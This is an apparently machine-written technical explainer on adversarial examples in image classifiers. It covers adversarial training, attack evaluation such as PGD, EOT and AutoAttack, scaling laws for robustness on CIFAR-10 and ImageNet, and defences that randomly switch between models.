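# Combining adversarial training with random model switching, and whether combined defences escape the robustness plateau

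## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Image classifiers are the usual test case. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, show a photograph of a pig that a network labels an airliner after a change too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, is the defence that has held up best. Intensifying this training tends to require more and more resources while adding less and less robustness, and the range where this happens is called the robustness plateau.

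AdvMS, a defence from 2020, is meant to get past the robustness plateau by adversarially training several models and randomly choosing one to answer each query. How robust such a combination appears depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Stronger attacks have broken many defences that had seemed robust against weak ones.

### How tiny changes add up

Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, making 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a linear classifier distinguishes cats from dogs by multiplying each number by a weight, adding up the products, and labelling the image "cat" if the total is above zero. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that one cat picture scores +0.9.

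Now suppose an attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker lowers the numbers with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by 0.96. The score drops to −0.06, so the model classifies the cat as a dog.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) generalises the argument. With a limit ε on each change, n inputs and an average weight size m, the attacker can shift the score by ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even if the limit on each change stays the same. With 100 inputs instead of 3,072, the attack above would lower the score by only 0.03. Random noise does far less damage because its changes mostly cancel out. If coin tosses decided the direction of each change in the cat picture,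 the score would typically move by about 0.017. Goodfellow and colleagues also ran the attack on a linear model (logistic regression) that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they are close to linear around a typical input. This claim has weaker support. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the regions on which a network is exactly linear. It found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the network has more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. So the sum above explains why small changes can be dangerous, but one straight step is often a poor way to attack a deep network.

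### The budget and the attacker

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 it is usually 8/255 per colour value, so a value of 100 on the 0–255 scale can become anything from 92 to 108. This is an ℓ∞ budget, which limits how much each value can change but not how many values can change.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients from them, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. For randomised defences, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses a white-box attacker who knows the whole defence and the probabilities of its random choices, but not their outcomes in advance. With random model switching, this attacker knows every model in the pool and how often each one is used, but not which one will be used next.

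### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks try to increase the model's loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image to find whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step that moves every value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss.

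Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every colour value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back to the nearest allowed value anything that has left the budget.
5. Repeat from step 2.

For example, an attack with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2 might start by randomly moving a colour value from 100 to 103. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the attack cuts back to 108, the highest value the budget allows. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the attack reverses direction, which a one-step attack cannot do.

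PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at different places with very similar losses. They took this as evidence for their conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Later attacks did somewhat better.

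### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

The same paper wrote adversarial training as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The attacker solves the maximisation inside the brackets, finding the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss while the weights stay fixed. The trainer solves the minimisation outside, choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data (the 𝔼).

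At each step of adversarial training, the trainer runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. This update is based on Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of a worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at the worst-case input. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the worst input only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

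If the inner attack is too weak, the model can lower its loss without becoming robust. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training against one-step attacks can produce a loss surface so sharply curved near each image that a single gradient points the wrong way. The training attack then fails and the loss is low, but perturbations made using other models still fool the model. A stronger inner attack avoids much of this problem but requires more computation. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, each training iteration with the common ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

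### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. The figure always belongs to a model and an attack together. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps per image and a budget of 8, then tried several attacks on it:

| Attack | Source of the perturbation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
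| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a second adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained on ordinary images | 86.0% |

The network is the same in every row. Adversarial risk is one minus robust accuracy under the best possible attack. Nobody has that attack, so measured robust accuracy can only be too high.

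Some papers instead report the attack success rate, where lower is better for the defender. Over all test images, this rate is 100% minus robust accuracy, or 54.2% for the twenty-step attack. Many authors count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives (87.3 − 45.8) / 87.3, or 47.5%, for the same result. To convert between the two measures, readers need to know the clean accuracy (the accuracy without any attack) and which images the authors counted.

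The accuracy of a random defence is also averaged over the random draws, so an image that fools three of five equally likely models counts as 40% correct. Athalye and colleagues sometimes counted an attack as successful only if the defence got the image wrong ten times out of ten, which makes a random defence look better than averaging does.

### Attacking a random defence

PGD needs a gradient, and a random defence gives a different one each time it draws a model. Suppose a pool holds models A and B with equal probability, and raising one colour value increases A's loss at a rate of 3 and decreases B's at a rate of 1. An attacker who samples B will lower the value, although raising it would increase the average loss.

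Expectation over transformation (EOT) fixes this by following the average:

$$\nabla_x \sum_i p_i\, L_i(x) = \sum_i p_i\, \nabla_x L_i(x)$$

where pᵢ is the probability of drawing model i. In the example the average rate is +1, so the attacker raises the value. When the random choices are too many to list, the attacker samples some at each step and averages those. A small pool of models needs no sampling, because the attacker can compute the whole sum.

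A randomised defence can appear robust when it is tested without EOT. Athalye and colleagues re-examined a defence that resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had attacked it using a small fixed set of resizings and padding patterns, measured 32.8% accuracy, and said that attacking over many more patterns was computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%, even under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

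Averaging can also fail when the members' gradients point in opposite directions, because they cancel and give the attacker little guidance even where some perturbation would fool several members. ARC, an attack designed for pools of this kind, goes through the models one by one instead.

### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

PGD also has settings that a careless or hopeful evaluator can get wrong, such as the step size and the choice of loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put together a standard test, AutoAttack, that leaves nothing to tune. It runs four attacks:

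- a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far;
- the same method with a different loss, which pushes the image towards nine wrong classes in turn and still works when a model's large output scores have flattened the usual gradient;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's output scores and no gradients.

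An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using varied attacks can reveal failures that a single attack misses. For example, one CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy under the first attack but 40.22% under all four.

AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models from published papers, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. For random defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step, as in EOT, and left out FAB because its perturbed inputs lie so close to the decision boundary that a slight change in the model can make the attack fail. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all nine cases they checked. For one defence that included adversarial training, it was 26.3% instead of the reported 52.8%.

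Croce and Hein rightly call AutoAttack a minimal test, because a fixed set of attacks cannot exploit the weak point of a defence invented after the set was chosen. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench lists each model's best known accuracy next to its AutoAttack accuracy.

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, with full knowledge of how it works. Athalye and colleagues built such attacks for nine defences from a single 2018 conference. Seven of the nine relied on making gradients useless, and the attacks completely defeated six of those seven. One defence combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding, which blocks the gradient by turning each colour value into a row of zeros and ones. Its designers reported 80% accuracy, but this fell to 30% when Athalye and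 colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients. The combination was less robust than adversarial training alone, which kept about 50% accuracy in the same comparison.

### Transfer, and three things called an ensemble

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, which is called transfer. Every defence that relies on several models is meant to limit transfer, because if every perturbation transferred perfectly, a pool of models would be no harder to fool than one of its members.

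The table above gives a first idea of how well attacks transfer between models. Seven-step PGD lowered the network's accuracy by 37.3 points when the attacker used the network's own gradients, and by 23.1 points, about 60% as much, when the perturbations came from a second adversarially trained copy. Perturbations from an ordinarily trained copy had almost no effect, so a pool that mixes the two kinds of model would behave differently from a pool of only adversarially trained ones.

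A defence could pick one of three such adversarially trained copies at random, while the attacker targets only one of them. If the other two behave like the second copy in the table, robust accuracy averages (50.0 + 64.2 + 64.2) / 3, or 59.5%. This appears to be a gain of nearly ten points over a single model, but the result doesn't show how much of that gain would remain if the attacker targeted all three copies.

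There are two common ways to use such a pool. A deterministic ensemble runs every model on every input and combines the outputs, for instance by averaging them, so five models take five times the computation per query. Random model switching, also known as a randomised ensemble, runs only one randomly drawn model on each input. Five models take five times the memory, but each query takes no more computation than with one model. With either method, the computation needed for training grows with the size of the pool.

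Ensemble adversarial training produces a single model, despite its name. Tramèr and colleagues generated adversarial examples on other models, whose weights stayed fixed, and added these transferred examples to the training data of the model they wanted to protect. In one-step adversarial training, the model's gradients can become distorted, which weakens the examples generated from them. Examples generated on other models avoid this problem because they don't depend on the gradients of the model being trained. The other models are not used after training.

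### Why two robustness figures rarely compare

Changing the attack can reverse the ranking of two defences. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested, a defence by Zhang and Wang had a reported robust accuracy of 60.6%, compared with 47.04% for a network trained by Mądry's group. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 36.64% and 44.04%. The difference between attacks can also be small. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their 40-step PGD attack gives a robust accuracy only about one point higher than AutoAttack does. Because the difference varies, subtracting a fixed amount from a figure obtained with another attack does not give a reliable AutoAttack figure.

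The budget matters at least as much. One random defence in Croce and Hein's test kept 47.97% accuracy at 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255.

Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks fit adversarial examples better under the same training, so a pool of five networks may be more robust than one of its members simply because it has five times the weights. It is fairer to compare the pool with a single network that took as much compute to train, using an equally strong attack at the same budget.

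## How far adversarial training alone has gone, and why its gains shrink

A combined defence has to beat the best single network that adversarial training can produce. On CIFAR-10, that appears to be the network from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), which keeps 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports a slightly higher 75.28%, but for a network modified after training. That network was still the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes and a usual budget of 4/255, the highest figure appears to be 71.0%, from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

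### The record so far

The table lists the main steps on CIFAR-10. In a name such as WideResNet-94-16, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width multiplier.

| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues' network | 87% | 44.04% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 with synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | the same with a modified architecture | 93.27% | 71.07% |
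| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2024 | the same after MeanSparse | 93.63% | 75.28% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues' vision transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% |

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rise from 44% to 71% took about six years. The next two years added about four points.

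MeanSparse adds a filter to the finished WideResNet-94-16. Amini and colleagues computed the mean and spread of each internal channel over the training images, and the filter replaces any value close to its channel's mean with the mean itself. Such values carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit many small changes to them. The filter also makes the gradient zero wherever it replaces a value, which can defeat a gradient attack without making the network any more robust. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found gains under black-box attacks, and their own adaptive attack lowered robust accuracy only slightly. Still, the filter added just 1.57 points, and a better adaptive attack could remove a gain of that size. The 74.97% is therefore the safer figure for what adversarial training achieves by itself.

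Progress on ImageNet came in one large jump, when Wang and colleagues beat the previous record by 11.4 points after training on DataComp-1B, a web-scale image collection. To reduce computation, they trained mostly on images 84 pixels across (5.12 billion samples), then on far fewer large images, and used two or three attack steps. Their second-largest network, trained the same way, reached 69.8%, and the largest scored 1.2 points higher.

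### Three kinds of plateau

The word "plateau" can refer to the training budget, to the resources spent on training, or to the labels of the test images.

The budget plateau appears when training allows larger perturbations. Raising the budget from zero to 8/255 makes a network far more robust, but further increases help less and less, because the perturbed versions of images from different classes start to overlap. If two images of different classes differ by at most 2ε in every colour value, an attacker with a budget of ε can turn both into the same picture, and no classifier can then label both correctly. On the 0–255 scale, this affects only images within 16 levels of each other at a budget of 8/255, but images within 64 levels at 32/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that PreActResNet-18, a small network,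 trained with ten-step adversarial training had an AutoAttack accuracy of 46.95% at a budget of 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

The scaling plateau appears when the perturbation budget stays fixed while network size, the number of training images or training time increases. Robust accuracy keeps rising, but each further percentage point requires a larger increase than the last.

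The label ceiling is a hard limit because some perturbations within the budget change an image so much that people no longer recognise the labelled object in it. The benchmark still counts only the original label as correct, so even a perfect classifier would lose accuracy on these images.

### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the scaling plateau by training eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They used three image generators at various settings to produce seven levels of image quality, and they varied the training set size from 5 million to 100 million images. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A perfect match scores 0, and their generators scored between 1.65 and 35.54.

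They trained with TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training. Its loss adds two parts: the ordinary loss on the clean image, and a weighted penalty for how much an attack changes the network's output. They then fitted a formula to this loss on test images:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

- A/N^α is the part of the loss that comes from the network's limited size. N is the number of parameters.
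- B′/D^β is the part that comes from limited training data. D is the number of training images.
- E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images.

The last two terms depend on data quality through B′ = B(1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E(1 + FID)^η, where ζ and η are fitted. With perfect synthetic images, FID is 0, so B′ = B and E′ = E. The fitted value of E is 0.48, and E′ rises to 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76. Imperfect images therefore add loss that more data of the same quality cannot remove.

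The first two terms produce the shrinking gains. Suppose α and β were both 0.3, and the two terms together added 0.20 to the loss. Training a network ten times larger on ten times as many images would take a hundred times the computation and halve both terms. The first hundredfold increase would lower the loss by 0.10, the next by 0.05 and the one after that by 0.025.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted A, B, E, α and β to 40 training runs on images from their best generator, then fitted the two quality exponents to runs on three other kinds of images. The formula accurately predicted the loss for two kinds they had left out of the fit. It failed on the worst images (FID 35.54), which required a more complicated formula.

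The fit also shows how to divide a given amount of computation between the network and its data. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations (FLOPs), compared with about 6 × N × D for a language model. The factor is so large partly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many places in the image, and partly because adversarial training makes each step take about nine times as much computation. For a fixed number of operations, the loss is lowest when N grows as computation to the power 0.48 and D as computation to the power 0.52. With a hundred times as much computation, the network should therefore be about nine times as large and trained on about eleven times as many images.

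By this rule, the 70.69% network of 2023 was too large for the computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images, and reached 71.59%. Larger training runs also helped. A WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples reached 73.71%.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% when extrapolated to unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about the same level. They estimate that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ operations to match humans, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their 73.71% network. Running 10³⁰ operations would take 25,000 current AI chips about 3,000 years.

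Results from new networks support the advice on dividing computation, but the limit near 90% is much less certain. It is 16 points above anything the team measured, and it depends on which formula is used. The same paper fits a plain power law, which has no E′ term and so no built-in limit. For images with an FID of 1.76, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, while the formula with E′ implies that the loss cannot fall below 0.56. Only much larger runs could show which formula is right.

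### A second study and a failed reproduction

Debenedetti and colleagues had reached a gloomier conclusion a year earlier. (The two studies are not fully independent, as Bhavya Kailkhura is an author of both.) They trained 320 CIFAR-10 models, covering every combination of:

- four WideResNet sizes and two activation functions;
- two loss functions and five numbers of attack steps;
- a short or a long training schedule;
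- one million synthetic images or none.

They then fitted a power law, accuracy = C × FLOPs^α, to the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of computation and found α = 0.01. Ten times the computation therefore multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which raises 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use, however, grew almost in proportion to computation.

This curve holds only for the training recipes that Debenedetti and colleagues tried. The 70.69% network of 2023 had the same WideResNet-70-16 architecture as their largest models, but it trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 400, on far more synthetic images from a better generator. With an exponent of 0.01, five times the computation should have added about one point to the 59.92% they reached with this architecture and their most compute-intensive settings. The actual difference was almost eleven points, largely because of the better data.

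The 59.92% falls short of the 63.58% reported by the group that devised those settings. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote their training code from scratch, compared it with the released code and checked it repeatedly, but could not close the gap. Their best model overall reached 60.14%. They suspect that the method is sensitive to small changes in training, though an unnoticed difference between the two programs could also explain the shortfall. Either way, the 3.7-point gap is nearly as large as the whole gain on CIFAR-10 between 2023 and 2025, so beating an older defence by a point or two in a single training run is weak evidence that a new one is better.

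### When the label no longer fits

To test whether the predicted limit was real, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their 73.71% network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people averaged about 64% correct, and GPT-4 got 44%. The people did much better on the unperturbed versions, though not perfectly, so some of the images were hard to recognise even before the attack.

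The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had made the image look like an object of that class. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clear.

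The estimate of human performance assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. Adding their average score on the rest gives 90.46%, close to the limit the scaling law predicts. This agreement is weak evidence because it comes from testing only three members of the research team on attacks against one network. Attacks on a more robust network might also produce more invalid images, since earlier work found that such attacks fool people more often. The ceiling could then fall as networks improve.

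Invalid images do not explain why networks' scores are stuck in the mid-seventies. Removing these images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

### Does robustness conflict with clean accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the features that make a classifier accurate can also make it fragile. Suppose a classifier must tell cats from dogs. Each image has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that indicates the right class 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features that average +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, each with a standard deviation of 1. For a cat, the weak features add up to 300 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses their sum is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature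 by 0.06 can move that average to −300, which cuts accuracy to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, but its clean accuracy is about five points lower.

Real networks do lose clean accuracy when they are made robust. Bunzel compared the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench at 8/255 with ordinary ones. The robust models' clean accuracy was on average 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary model, and 7.6 points below that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. On small networks, new methods have sometimes raised one kind of accuracy only by lowering the other. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares a method from 2020, which has 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy, with one from 2023, which has 81.90% and 49.40%. The average of the two figures is almost the same for both methods, at 65.60%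 and 65.65%.

But this conflict is probably not the main reason for the shrinking gains, because the most robust networks have not lost the most clean accuracy. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points of clean accuracy, about half the average gap. Wu and colleagues' network is both more robust and more accurate on clean images than the WideResNet-94-16 as Bartoldson and colleagues trained it, before MeanSparse. Wu and colleagues also varied the weight that TRADES gives to robustness. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, but robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with a weight of 3 and then fell to 70.69%.

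Better training methods can also improve both figures slightly. *Generalist++* (2025), which combines ordinary and adversarial training, raised the clean accuracy of an ImageNet network from 64.02% to 65.48% and its AutoAttack accuracy by 0.92 points. The two kinds of accuracy may still conflict at the far end of the curve, but current networks can still improve on one without getting worse on the other.

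### Too little data and robust overfitting

Schmidt and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), gave a different explanation. They proved that, in a simple mathematical model, a robust classifier can need many more training examples than an ordinary one, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. A classifier trained on few examples has small errors in all its weights. On clean images these errors mostly cancel out, as random noise did in the cat example. An attacker can make them add up by pushing each input in the direction of its weight's error. More examples shrink the errors, which leaves the attacker less to exploit.

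The evidence for this explanation is strong. Wu and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic images and tested it with 40-step PGD. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with only CIFAR-10's own training images, 71.29% when half the images were synthetic, and 73.77% when 90% were. Clean accuracy rose too, from 77.16% to 94.40%. In a smaller test with another vision transformer, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also found that more training samples lowered both clean and robust error.

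Rice, Wong and Kolter described a related problem, robust overfitting, in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020). In ordinary training, a network can usually train long after it fits its training images without getting worse on new ones. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through and then falls, even as it keeps rising on the training images. Many practitioners therefore keep the best intermediate version of the network instead of the last one.

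Recent networks are still much more robust on training images than on test images. Amini and colleagues measured this gap for the 71.07% network of 2023, using one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Robust accuracy was 93.44% on training images and 73.87% on test images, a gap of almost 20 points. The gap in clean accuracy was only 6 points.

Synthetic data seems to prevent the later decline, though. Wu and colleagues always used the final version of each network, without looking for an earlier peak, and their large vision transformer reached 72.17% at 2,000 epochs and 74.97% at 10,000. A shortage of data therefore explains most of the older plateau, and robust overfitting looks largely like a symptom of that shortage. The scaling law suggests that gains will keep shrinking even with plentiful data, because the returns to both network size and data still diminish.

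### What an escape would look like

A defence can be better than a single network and still have the same plateau. The figures below are invented to illustrate this. Each column gives robust accuracy, and training compute increases tenfold with each row.

| Training computation | Single network | Moved up by a constant | Steeper rise | Longer rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 62% | 61% | 60% |
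| 10 | 66% | 68% | 69% | 66% |
| 100 | 69% | 71% | 75% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 70.5% | 72.5% | 79% | 78% |

The defence that moves the curve up by a constant is always two points better than the single network, but the last tenfold increase adds the same 1.5 points to each, so its returns diminish in the same way. A defence counts as escaping the plateau only if its curve rises more steeply, so that every increase adds more than it would for the single network, or rises for longer, so that the early gains are the same but do not fade.

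If the scaling law is right, better synthetic data would lower the loss at the top of the range without making the curve any steeper. At 10²⁵ operations, perfect images would lower the predicted loss from 0.61 to 0.53 and the limit E′ from 0.56 to 0.48. Both fall by 0.08, so the curve shifts down by a constant. The improvement is still worth having because it raises the level at which robustness finally settles.

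A comparison at a single level of computation cannot distinguish these cases, because all three defences in the table could perform alike at that level. The comparison needs at least three levels, and the gain over the single network has to grow from each level to the next by more than the variation between repeated training runs. For a pool of models, the computation includes training every member, and the attack at each level has to target the whole pool. The trainer would test for an escape from the budget plateau by raising the training budget instead of the computation, while keeping the attacker's budget fixed. A pool escapes if its robust accuracy is still rising at training budgets where the single network's has levelled off.

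## Random switching between ordinary models

Adversarial training makes a single model harder to fool. Random model switching instead chooses at random among several unmodified models, so attackers don't know which one will process their input. The idea comes from moving target defence, the computer security practice of repeatedly changing a system so that attackers cannot rely on what they have learned about it.

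An ordinarily trained network has almost no robustness against a white-box attacker, so a pool of such networks shows what switching can do by itself. Two networks with the same architecture and training data end up with different weights if training starts from different random values, and a perturbation that fools one may fail on the other. An attacker can fool the whole pool only by finding a weakness that its members share. But even if no perturbation transfers, an attacker who can fool one of N equally likely models succeeds with probability 1/N.

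### Choosing how often to use each model

Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, treated switching as a game in which the defender chooses the probability of using each network, and the attacker learns these probabilities and picks the best attack. They trained three kinds of network on the MNIST handwritten digits and made an FGSM attack against each, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how often each attack fooled each network.

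| Network that answers | Attack on the convolutional network | Attack on the multilayer perceptron | Attack on the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.4% | 52.5% | 25.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 63.6% | 98.0% | 61.9% |
| Recurrent | 64.3% | 75.9% | 90.4% |

The defender's best single choice is the convolutional network, which the attacker can fool 88.4% of the time. If the defender uses each network a third of the time, the attacker does best with the attack on the multilayer perceptron, which succeeds (52.5 + 98.0 + 75.9) / 3 = 75.5% of the time. Solving the game gives a better mix of 27.4% convolutional, 6.1% perceptron and 66.5% recurrent. All three attacks then succeed about 70.8% of the time, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them.

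The gain depends on how differently the networks respond to the same attack. Sengupta and colleagues measured this with a score they call differential immunity:

$$\delta = \min_u \frac{h_u - l_u + 1}{h_u + 1}$$

For each attack u, hᵤ is the percentage of images on which it fools the most vulnerable network, and lᵤ is the percentage for the least vulnerable one. The score is the lowest value across all attacks. It is 1 if every attack has at least one network it never fools, and close to 0 if some attack fools all the networks almost equally often. For the digit networks, the attack on the convolutional network gives the lowest value, (88.4 − 63.6 + 1) / (88.4 + 1), or 0.29. The score uses only the highest and lowest rates, so it doesn't show whether one network resists an attack or most of them do.

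On ImageNet, Sengupta and colleagues tested six well-known networks against universal perturbations, each of which adds one fixed pattern to every image. The best single network kept 22.2% accuracy under its worst attack, while random switching with optimised probabilities kept 42%. Calculated from the same figures, switching with equal probabilities would have given 35.4%.

These results hold only for the attacks in the game, each of which targets a single network. A perturbation optimised against all the networks together might have a high success rate against every one of them. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes this objection and describes switching among a few known models as a weak form of moving target defence.

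Sengupta and colleagues also tried switching between adversarially trained digit networks, an early version of what AdvMS later proposed. A stronger iterative attack fooled the convolutional network 20% of the time, the perceptron 10% and the recurrent network 40%. Choosing among the three uniformly at random gives the attack a 23.3% success rate, which is worse than always using the convolutional network. The paper reports about 24% for the optimised mix, but its figures imply about 16% for a mix of 60% convolutional and 40% perceptron. The rates for this attack come from only 20 images, so one image changes a network's rate by five percentage points.

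### Training models to fail on different images

MTDeep takes its networks as given. In *MULDEF*, Srisakaokul, Yang and colleagues (2018) tried to make the models differ. They started with an ordinary model, generated adversarial examples against it, and trained a second model on the original training images plus some of these examples, correctly labelled. The third model also learned from examples made against the second, and so on up to five models. MULDEF then sends each query to one of the five at random.

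MULDEF trains each new model on adversarial examples made against earlier models whose weights no longer change, rather than against the model being trained, as adversarial training does. Each new model therefore learns to resist attacks on its predecessors but not attacks on itself. On CIFAR-10, with PGD and a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), each model had 15% to 19% accuracy on examples made against it and about 66% on examples made against one of the other models. An attack on one model should therefore leave the five-model pool with an average accuracy of about (17 + 4 × 66) / 5, or 56%. Srisakaokul and colleagues measured 55.91%, compared with 15.20% for the original model alone.

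They then tested an adaptive attack that follows the gradient of the sum of all five losses. When each model is equally likely to be chosen, this gradient has the same direction as the one used in EOT. Accuracy fell to 22.69%, which reduced the pool's advantage over the original model from 40.7 points to 7.5. On MNIST, the same change of attack lowered accuracy from 73.51% to 22.40%. Most of the apparent robustness was therefore due to the earlier attack targeting only one model at a time.

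Robust accuracy levelled off at seven to ten models, even under the weaker attacks. The defence also slightly reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, from 76.20% to 73.18%.

### Switching parts of a network

A pool of whole networks needs a full set of weights for each member. In *Block Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), a different group from the one that set the ImageNet record, switched only the lower layers. They trained five networks separately and kept only the lower part of each as a parallel channel. They then attached one new upper part and trained the whole network again with a random channel active at each step, so that the shared upper part learned to work with all five channels.

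They tested it with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that produces a wrong class chosen by the attacker. On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled an ordinary network every time, the five-channel version 22.2% of the time and a nine-channel version 12.1% of the time. Most of the improvement came from the first four channels. But the attack favours small perturbations, and an image that only just crosses one channel's decision boundary can easily fail to fool the next. The attack also used single random gradients instead of averaging them, so its low success rates may be due more to its own weaknesses than to the strength of the defence.

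The same group extended this approach in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Hierarchical random switching (HRS) divides a network into a chain of blocks and gives each block several parallel channels with the same structure but different weights. For every input, a switcher picks one channel in each block at random. The chosen channels form a path, which is a complete network of the original size, so a query takes about as much computation as it would in the original network.

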